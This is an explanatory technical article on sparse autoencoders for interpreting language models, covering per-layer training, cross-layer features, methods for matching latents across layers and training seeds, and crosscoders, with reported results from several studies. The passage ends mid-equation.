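# Sparse autoencoders trained one layer at a time: features that span layers, and results that change between training runs

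## What a sparse autoencoder does, and how two of them are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the model and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions, drawn from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could recognise, such as a percent sign or a legal citation. Since 2023, SAEs have been one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers have repeatedly raised two doubts about them. The first is that a separate SAE is usually trained for each layer, so nothing in training connects the layers. The second is that runs that differ only in their random starting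 weights can end with partly different dictionaries.

### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers this produces along the way are the model's activations. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions. An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone: it maps the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back down. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there before, so that if $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$,

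$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the recursion to show that the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have written up to that layer. A direction that a block writes at layer 3 is therefore still present at layer 10 unless a block in between cancels it.

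Single neurons are poor units for reading such vectors because they often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at once, the interference between them stays tolerably small.

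Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons with mixed meanings are weak evidence for it, because Bricken and colleagues found them even in models trained to be so sparse that superposition could not occur. SAEs are nonetheless based on this hypothesis. If each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions out of very many, then searching for sparse sums might recover those directions.

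### The equations, and four ways to enforce sparsity

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. An SAE with $M$ units, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$, computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder produces $M$ activations $z_i$, the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder adds up what remains: $\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. A latent is one unit, with its encoder vector (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$) and its decoder vector $d_i$. The dictionary is the set of all decoder vectors. Early papers used "feature" both for latents and for the concepts in the model that latents might capture. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used "latent" in *Gemma Scope* to keep the two apart. The distinction matters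 here because much of the dispute is over whether latents correspond to features at all.

Training minimises the squared error plus, in some variants, a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

Older dictionary-learning methods find the coefficients for each vector by solving an optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass through its encoder. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because it could handle 8 billion data points. They also worried that a stronger solver might find features that the model itself cannot access.

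Ideally, the penalty would be the number of active latents, called the L0 norm, but this count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it. The original method, also used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), penalises the L1 norm instead. In this method, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and $S(z)$ is the sum of the activations. The L1 penalty also makes the activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If an input is exactly $a$ times one unit-length decoder vector $d$, and a single latent represents it, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation stays below $a$ however long training lasts.

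The L1 penalty also has a loophole, because halving the encoder's output and doubling the decoder vectors halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder vector at length one (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). This makes dictionaries easier to compare, because their decoder vectors then differ only in direction.

TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. TopK avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly, but it uses as many latents for a trivial token as for a difficult one.

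Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. In their trained SAE, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. Because an input's code should not depend on the other inputs in the batch, they replaced the rule after training with a fixed threshold, the average across batches of the smallest activation kept.

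JumpReLU, the fourth mechanism, gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with the L0 penalty itself, and replace the missing gradient with an estimate when a value is close to its threshold. This takes some tuning, since the researcher sets $\lambda$ and finds out only afterwards how many latents it leaves active.

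### Dead latents and explained variance

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, only 7% died in their largest SAE. Smaller dictionaries also have dead latents. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports about 20% dead in standard ReLU SAEs with some 4,000 latents. A dead latent still has a decoder vector, so anyone comparing two dictionaries must decide whether to count it.

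The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert x_k - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Because errors that look small here can still upset the model, researchers also feed the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this with the 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Neither test looks at which directions do the rebuilding. Two dictionaries with few directions in common can score equally well on both.

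### Why one SAE per layer

A dictionary can mathematically cover more than one layer. Cunningham and colleagues noted that Yun and colleagues had fitted a single dictionary to all the residual-stream layers of a language model in 2021. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They ran the model over text, saved the activations at one layer, and trained a dictionary on the saved vectors. A training run on 5 to 50 million vectors from a small model took under an hour on one GPU. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with only one layer, so they did not have to choose between one layer and several. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used a single layer five-sixths of the way through the network.

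Public suites then made it standard to train SAEs one layer at a time. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of two of the company's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the latents to overlap. Training took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Storing the activations for eight billion tokens from one site in one layer of the 9B model takes about 100 tebibytes of disk, and the team ran separate data servers for each site and layer.

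At that scale, independent jobs are more practical because each SAE needs only its own layer's activations, and a failed or badly tuned run can be repeated without touching the others. A dictionary that spans layers needs the activations of all those layers for the same token at the same time, and Barez and colleagues say such methods need substantially more compute. Per-layer SAEs therefore prevailed because they were more convenient. These reasons are not evidence that features are confined to single layers, and Cunningham's team suggested as early as 2023 that training might improve if it used the features found in adjacent layers.

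Cunningham and colleagues describe an "ambitious dream" for these dictionaries called enumerative safety, which is to list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of that list, and so guarantee that it will not behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving people. This requires the list to be complete and the features to be something definite, but the early papers did not claim that features are definite. Bricken's team took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Cunningham's team varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They read this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one.

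### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test whether a unique decomposition exists. The latents of an SAE have no inherent order. Reordering the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way changes the weight matrices but not the function the SAE computes. Latent 500 in one run therefore has no particular relation to latent 500 in another, so comparing two runs requires first finding which latents correspond.

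The standard measure is cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Many papers treat two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This threshold is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of the small language model GPT-2 Small, the best match for a random direction among 32,000 other random directions would reach only about 0.15.

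There are two common ways to pair latents. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in dictionary A with the latent in B that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so several latents in A may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent once, in the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying every permutation.

A made-up case with three latents on each side shows how the results can differ. Let $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ lie in one plane, at angles of 0, 40, 15 and −50 degrees, and let $a_3$ and $b_3$ both point straight out of it. The cosines are:

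| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, and $a_3$ with $b_3$. The mean cosine is 0.96 and all three pairs exceed the 0.7 threshold, so by this count B contains everything in A. The Hungarian algorithm can use $b_1$ only once. It pairs $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_1$ with $b_2$, because this gives a total cosine of 2.55, compared with 1.97 if $a_1$ is paired with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$. The mean drops to 0.85, and $a_1$ now falls below the threshold even though B contains a nearly identical direction. Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on whether one starts from A or B. Starting from B, both $b_1$ and $b_2$ match $a_1$, nothing matches $a_2$, and only two of the three pairs pass.

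In real dictionaries such collisions seem to be uncommon. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching on principle, but found that using nearest neighbours instead hardly changes the fraction of shared latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use nearest neighbours because finding them takes much less computation. When they repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm, 97.8% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both.

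The choice of vectors can matter too. Gerasimov's team compares only decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm separately on encoder and decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same kind of double test. This test is stricter than comparing decoder vectors alone, so percentages from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

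A deeper objection is that two latents with similar directions can behave differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular decoder vectors and fire in exact proportion to each other. Both can happen even when each SAE reconstructs its inputs exactly.

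Pairing also works poorly when a latent splits, so that one latent in A corresponds to two narrower ones in B. Suppose the two narrower latents share the original's decoder vector and divide its activity between them, each taking half of the total squared activation. Each then has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of only $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, and one-to-one matching can count only one of them. Suvorikova and colleagues propose spreading each latent's weight over several counterparts instead. Most published figures still use pairwise cosines, which are best read as measuring whether the same directions recur.

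### Two separate questions

Researchers use this tool for two kinds of comparison. The first is between the dictionaries of adjacent layers. A high cosine similarity suggests that a feature has persisted from one layer to the next. A low one could mean that the feature has disappeared, that the model has moved it to a new direction, or that several layers build it jointly, in which case no single layer's dictionary would show all of it. Crosscoders, whose latents read from and write to several layers at once, are one attempt to avoid having to match features between layers.

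The second comparison is between SAEs trained on the same model, data and layer, with only the seed changed. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Any mismatch therefore comes from the training of the SAE itself. In Paulo and Belrose's largest test, on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so even that large collection cannot be used for this comparison.

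Answering one of these questions would not answer the other. Every training run could produce the same dictionary, and that dictionary could still miss features that the model spreads over several layers. Covering all the layers would not guarantee that the next run produced the same dictionary.

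## What separate per-layer dictionaries miss, and what linking them afterwards recovers

Training one SAE per layer is convenient, but critics point to three problems. A feature that persists through many layers takes up a latent in each layer's dictionary. A feature that several MLPs write together may be too weak in each one to get a latent in any dictionary. And because each SAE is trained separately, nothing makes a latent at one layer correspond to a particular latent at the next. Defenders of per-layer SAEs answer that researchers can link latents across layers after training, and several methods now do this.

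### One concept, twelve latents

Suppose a 12-layer model detects at layer 1 that a text is in French, and the direction representing this stays unchanged in the residual stream up to layer 12. All 12 residual-stream SAEs are trained on activations that contain this direction, so each learns a latent for it. Researchers often summarise a model's computation in a circuit diagram, whose nodes are latents and whose arrows are causal effects. Here the diagram has 12 nodes and 11 arrows for this one concept, and each arrow shows only that the feature persists from one layer to the next.

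Mistakes also accumulate over long chains. If a researcher picks the right successor 95% of the time at each step, only $0.95^{11} \approx 57\%$ of 11-step chains are right from end to end.

Per-layer SAEs need more latents when features combine. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Anthropic, describes a hypothetical case in which two features are present from layer $L$ onwards. MLPs at layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three persist to layer $L+4$. Per-layer SAEs would need five latents for each of the original features and three for the new one, or 13 in all, while an ideal dictionary for all the layers would need three.

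Duplication also wastes compute. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) cites Llama Scope, a suite of 256 SAEs for the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, and argues that such suites require a lot of compute and often learn redundant features. Users also have to find out which SAE is relevant to their input or concept.

### Features that several layers write together

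In ordinary superposition, a feature is spread over several neurons in one layer. Lindsey and colleagues argue that it could also be spread over neurons in several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. Two consecutive MLPs behave almost like one wider MLP, because they read nearly the same vector and their outputs add up. The only difference is that the second MLP can also read the first one's output. So if a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could split a single step over several layers.

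An L1 penalty could make per-layer SAEs miss a feature that several layers write together. The penalty shrinks activations by $\lambda/2$ and leaves no activation for a feature smaller than $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.6$, so the cut-off is 0.3. If one MLP writes the feature at size 1, an SAE on that MLP's output represents it with an activation of 0.7. If four MLPs each write a quarter of it, each contribution is 0.25, and the loss of each MLP's SAE is lowest when no latent fires for the feature. The feature is then missing from all four dictionaries, even though the model represents it as strongly as before. TopK has a similar effect, because a contribution gets a latent only if it is among the $k$ largest at its own layer.

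The argument is weaker for SAEs on the residual stream, where the contributions add up. If all four MLPs write in the same direction, the feature has size 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 after each successive layer, and its activations are 0, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7. The residual-stream SAEs find the feature, but in them it appears one layer late and then grows, and a reader can't tell that four MLPs built it in parallel.

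The evidence for cross-layer superposition in real models is still indirect. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of a model and found that many of its features gained strength gradually over several layers, as cross-layer superposition predicts. But they point out that a feature produced by one layer and merely amplified by the next would look the same, and that telling the two apart would require analyzing the circuits involved.

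### Nothing in the loss connects the layers

If $\theta_\ell$ stands for all the weights of the SAE at layer $\ell$, training a whole suite amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suite}} = \sum_{\ell} \mathcal{L}_\ell(\theta_\ell).$$

Each set of weights appears in only one term of the summed loss, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising each term separately. Reordering the latents at layer 5 leaves the summed loss unchanged, whatever the order at layer 6. The loss also doesn't require neighbouring dictionaries to divide concepts equally finely, so the problem of split latents arises between layers too.

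Lindsey and colleagues accept that grouping latents by similarity after training could in theory remove the duplicates, but they expect this to be hard in practice because SAE training is random. When a latent has no counterpart at the next layer, the model may have changed the feature, or the next layer's SAE may have learned a different selection of features.

### How features change between adjacent layers

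In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) measured how much neighbouring dictionaries overlap, using existing residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers. They recorded all activations over 10 million tokens and scored every pair of latents in adjacent layers, more than six billion pairs. The scores depend on when latents fire, not on their directions. They include ordinary correlation, necessity (how often the earlier latent fired when the later one did) and sufficiency (how often the later one fired when the earlier one did).

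Balcells and colleagues count a latent as passed through if its activations correlate at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent at the next layer. A chain of latents for the word "panic" meets this standard through six successive layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. They conclude that such latents take up space in the dictionaries without adding information, as in the made-up example of the French text.

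By the same standard, however, more than half of the latents at each layer appear or disappear there, and the share reaches 80% in the later layers. The threshold is strict, and some of the turnover could come from SAE training rather than the model.

Some of the new latents look like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia behaves roughly like an AND gate, because it almost never fires unless two layer-1 latents do, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia. A layer-1 latent for the word "Life" behaves like an OR gate, because it almost always fires when either of two earlier latents does, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". Other features become more specific in later layers. A layer-2 latent responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, while a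 related layer-4 latent responds only to evidence in court.

Balcells and colleagues checked whether the features that disappear are gone or the next SAE had failed to learn them. If the SAE had failed to learn a feature, the feature should show up in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. They measured this error along the lost latent's decoder vector and found no sign of the feature, so they think that such features end, split or merge. The test covers only the old direction and would miss a feature that had moved to a new one.

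All these links are based on correlation. When the team switched off earlier latents to see how later ones changed, correlation only weakly predicted the size of the causal effect. Some pairs also fire together on so few tokens that their correlation may be due to chance.

### One dictionary for all the layers

If neighbouring layers share much of their content, one dictionary might serve them all. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested this with an ordinary TopK autoencoder and changed only its training data. They treated the residual-stream vector at each layer as a separate example, so $n_T$ tokens and $n_L$ layers give $n_T n_L$ examples. In effect, this ties the weights of all the per-layer SAEs. To keep later layers, which have larger activations, from dominating the loss, they standardised the inputs and divided the reconstruction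 error by the variance. Most of their results use 32 active latents per vector and 64 times as many latents as the model has dimensions.

In the small open model Pythia-70M, the shared dictionary reconstructs activations about as well as separate SAEs of the same size trained on each layer. Both left between 7% and 14% of the variance unexplained at each of the first five layers. The shared dictionary achieves this even though an SAE trained on one layer reconstructs other layers poorly. The first layer's SAE left 7% unexplained at its own layer, but 38% at the second and 63% at the third. On larger models from other families, the shared dictionary left more unexplained, 21% for Gemma 2 2B and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. It uses fewer latents than a set of separate SAEs, but training it takes about as much compute as training one for every layer on the same tokens.

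Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. To test this, they treated the layer at which a latent is active as a random variable $L$, weighted by how strongly the latent fires at each layer, and measured its variance. If a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, equally strongly, the variance of $L$ is 9 over the two tokens together but 0 for each token alone. A latent that fires equally strongly at every layer from 3 through 12 has a variance of 8.25 on a single token.

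The results look much more like the latent that fires at one layer at a time. With $J$ for the latent and $T$ for the token, the team computed two ratios:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} \approx 54\text{–}88\%, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]} \approx 1\text{–}10\%.$$

A typical latent is active at many different layers over many tokens (the large ratio on the left), but at only a few layers, often just one, on any single token (the small ratio on the right). The layer at which a latent fires varies widely between prompts and much less within a prompt.

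This weakens the argument from persistence, at least for features that keep the same direction. The panic chain is compatible with this, because Balcells and colleagues matched latents by when they fire, and each layer's SAE could use a different direction. A multi-layer SAE uses one decoder vector per latent across all layers, so one latent can't match a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer. Feature directions do seem to change. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained, most features' directions were more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong.

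Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for the drift by passing each layer's vectors through a tuned lens, a previously trained map that translates them towards the final layer's coordinates. This only modestly increased the number of layers at which a latent fired on a single token, so either the drift is too complicated for such a map to undo or many features really are active at only a few layers. The limit of 32 active latents may also contribute, since a persistent feature drops out of the code once 32 others are stronger.

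The shared dictionary removes duplicates, but it doesn't address cross-layer superposition because it still encodes each layer's vector separately. Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the vectors of all layers into one input, which they think might suit cross-layer superposition better. They dropped this approach because it produces a single code for all layers, which can't show how information moves between layers.

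### Linking finished dictionaries: SAE Match

Per-layer SAEs can follow a feature whose direction changes from layer to layer, provided that someone works out which latents in different layers represent it. This is the main argument for keeping them, and a practical one is that large public suites already exist. SAE Match matches latents across layers using the SAE weights alone. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) tests it mainly on Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. The method has three steps.

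Balagansky and colleagues first put the weights on a common scale. Gemma Scope's decoder vectors all have length one, although activations grow from layer to layer. The JumpReLU thresholds $\theta_i$ grow with the activations, so they move the thresholds into the weights, which they call folding. They divide each latent's encoder vector and bias by $\theta_i$, multiply its decoder vector by $\theta_i$ and set the threshold to 1. The SAE's output stays the same, because an activation of $z_i/\theta_i$ times a decoder vector $\theta_i d_i$ is still $z_i d_i$. The lengths of the decoder vectors now reflect the size of the activations at their layer.

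The method then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest squared distance between the weights of paired latents. For the decoders, this means finding the reordering $P$ that minimises

$$\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(A)} - W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(B)} P \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of squared differences between all entries of the two matrices. This is the same type of assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves. Finally, to link layers that are further apart, the team chains the pairings, so that the match from A to C is the match from A to B followed by the match from B to C.

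Balagansky and colleagues judged the pairs by giving a language model the automatically written descriptions of both latents and asking whether they meant the same thing. Up to layer 10, the model labelled almost none of the pairs as the same. After that the share rose, and features stayed recognisably similar for about five layers. The researchers attribute the poor matches in early layers partly to the SAEs they chose, whose sparsity varies sharply there, from 141 active latents per token at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they used SAEs with more even sparsity, the matches predicted the next layer's activations better.

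They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activations at layer $t$, reordered the latents according to the matching, decoded them with the dictionary of layer $t+1$ and let the model continue from there. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But this is weaker evidence for the matching than it seems, because passing on layer $t$'s own reconstruction, with no matching, worked better in the early layers and at least as well in the later ones. Adjacent layers in the second half of the model are similar enough that almost any sensible substitute for the skipped layer's output works.

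One-to-one matching also assigns a partner to every latent, even those with no real counterpart. Balagansky and colleagues found matched pairs that were far apart and had unrelated meanings, and they acknowledge that some features can't be matched one-to-one.

### Feature-flow graphs

Several of the same researchers then dropped the one-to-one rule. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, ask where each feature came from. They start with the decoder vector of a latent in the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and find its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in three other dictionaries: those for the residual stream before the layer, for the output of the layer's MLP and for the output of its attention block. The pattern of similarities suggests an origin:

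| Similarity to the earlier residual stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | The layer carried the feature over |
| high | high | The layer processed an existing feature |
| low | high | The layer created the feature |
| low | low | Cosine similarity gives no answer |

Applying the same step to each match in turn leads back towards the first layer and produces a flow graph of the feature's history. Laptev and colleagues chain short steps because meanings change too much to compare distant layers directly.

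When the graphs were checked against activations in Gemma 2 2B, latents with high cosine similarity did tend to fire together. In the first five layers or so, many active latents had no active match in any of the three places. After layer 18, fewer features seemed to originate in the MLPs and more came from the layer before.

They then tested the links causally by subtracting a matched predecessor's contribution from the activations and checking whether the later latent still fired. Removing the nearest neighbour switched off the later latent much more often than removing a random one of the five nearest, so the ranking by cosine similarity carries causal information. The effect was smaller when a latent had several active predecessors, presumably because the others kept it active.

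The graphs also helped with steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening chosen latents. To stop the model writing about scientific concepts, the team picked ten latents, traced them back through the graphs, and weakened the related latents in earlier layers too. At a given text quality, this suppressed the topic better than weakening only the original ten. Using the graphs to promote a topic also had a stronger effect, but often made the text less coherent.

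### Training each layer to predict the next layer's code

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) learns the links during training. It keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but adds the missing term for these links to the loss. The dictionaries are transcoders, which predict the activations at one point in the model from those at another, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder takes the residual stream before a layer and predicts the residual stream after it.

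Training has two phases. In the first, every transcoder learns to predict the next activation vector with 64 active latents, and the last one learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities. The second phase allows only 32 active latents and runs backwards from the output. The last transcoder is trained further on the output probabilities and then frozen. The one before it makes its prediction $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$, which the frozen encoder of the following layer turns into a sparse code $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$. Its loss is the distance to the code that the same encoder produces from the model's real activations:

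$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert_2^2.$$

That transcoder is then frozen in turn, and the procedure moves back one layer at a time to the input.

To measure how well latents line up across layers, Kaneko and colleagues multiply each latent's decoder vector by the encoder vectors of the next layer, which shows how strongly that latent can influence each latent there. With their method, in GPT-2 Large, 55% of a latent's total influence goes to five of the 20,480 latents at the next layer, compared with 23% for ordinary SAEs and 37% for crosscoders. A version that used one encoder for all layers reached only 21%, so forcing latents to keep the same index throughout the model does not line them up.

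High scores on this measure are partly built in, because the training loss rewards a close fit between neighbouring codes. A score can also be high when one layer predicts the next poorly. When the team trained a direct map from one sparse code to the next, bypassing the model's activations, concentration was even higher, averaging 77% over eight models. But one layer's encoder values then predicted only 31% of the variance in the next layer's, compared with 32% when the team passed the activations on unchanged and 59% with the full method. In GPT-2 Large, a version with the same amount of training but without the sparse target put only 31% of a latent's influence on its top five successors, so the improvement comes from the new loss term.

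To check meaning directly, Kaneko and colleagues paired 50 latents with their strongest successors, then used one language model to describe each latent and another to judge whether the two descriptions matched. By this measure, 72% of the pairs matched, compared with 48% for SAEs trained on their effect on the model's output and 2% for random pairs. They consider this result preliminary. Steering gives more independent support. Their method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, at equal disturbance to the model's output. Training for GPT-2 Large took 3.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SAEs and 6.2 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read at one layer and write to all later MLP outputs.

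This method's success partly supports the critics' point, since it works by connecting the layers during training. It also doesn't remove the duplication. In GPT-2 Large, a feature about positive reviews is easy to follow from layer 14 to layer 17 because it has a clear successor at each step, but it still takes up four latents, one in each layer.

### What the links miss

Laptev and colleagues started from latents with similar decoder vectors and asked whether one affects the other. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for causal effects first and then asked whether cosine similarity would have found them. They studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with SAEs on the residual stream before and after the step and on the MLP output in between. From 20 million tokens, they collected 262,735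 triples in which an existing feature and an MLP feature together predicted a later feature better than either did alone. For each triple, they removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

Strong effects occurred in 38,125 triples, or 14.5%. The rate rose to 70% when the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the later feature, so a high similarity is a good sign of a causal link. But in 88% of the strong triples, neither the existing feature nor the MLP feature reached a similarity of 0.7, so a flow graph with the usual threshold would miss all of those links. In 62%, neither reached 0.4.

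In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller share of strong triples (54%) fell below 0.7, and only 19% fell below 0.4, so the result may depend heavily on the model, the layer or the SAEs. The test also counts only effects that pass through the MLP, which leaves out features that merely persist. Cosine matching could still be reliable for those features while missing most of the cases in which a layer computes something new, which matter most for explaining a model's behaviour.

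The main results for both SAE Match and flow graphs come from Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose argue that the success of SAE Match probably depends on this shared seed. It gives SAEs of the same size identical starting weights. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so a latent that starts in the same direction at both layers may well end up representing the same feature. With different seeds, even two identical layers would match poorly. If two runs on the same data share only 30% of their latents, as in Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries of those layers would appear to differ by 70%.

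Paulo and Belrose did not test this explanation. Balagansky and colleagues found that comparing the dictionaries without reordering worked badly, with large distances for all the SAE weights. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which shared starting weights keep latents in place, because latent 500 at one layer would then often correspond to latent 500 at the next. An average could still hide a minority of latents that did stay in place, and shared starting weights might lead both SAEs to learn the same features in a different order. Retraining a few layers with different seeds and repeating the matching would settle the question.

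Even if Paulo and Belrose are right, the individual links can still be real. When removing one latent switches off another, the two are connected, however their dictionaries came to contain matching latents. But results from Gemma Scope would then overstate how many latents find a partner in suites whose SAEs start from different weights, because Gemma Scope's SAEs share a seed. Using the same seed throughout may even be an easy way to improve the result for anyone who plans to link dictionaries afterwards.

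Linking cannot recover a feature that has no latent at any layer, whatever the seed or similarity measure. In the example where four MLPs each write a quarter of a feature, none of the four MLP-output dictionaries contains a decoder vector for it, so there is nothing to match. Finding it requires a dictionary trained on several layers at once, such as a crosscoder or a CLT. Even that may not be enough, since *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on improving crosscoders, reports that only one or two layers effectively drive the average latent in a standard crosscoder.

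## Whether dictionaries trained across layers find the missing features

A crosscoder computes one sparse code for a token from its activations at all layers, then reconstructs the activations at every layer from that code. A single latent can therefore represent a feature in every layer where it occurs. Each latent has its own decoder vector at every layer, so unlike a latent in the multi-layer SAE, it can represent a feature whose direction changes between layers.

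### The crosscoder and its penalty

Let $x_\ell$ be a token's activation vector at layer $\ell$. Lindsey and colleagues compute the code and the reconstructions as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and minimise

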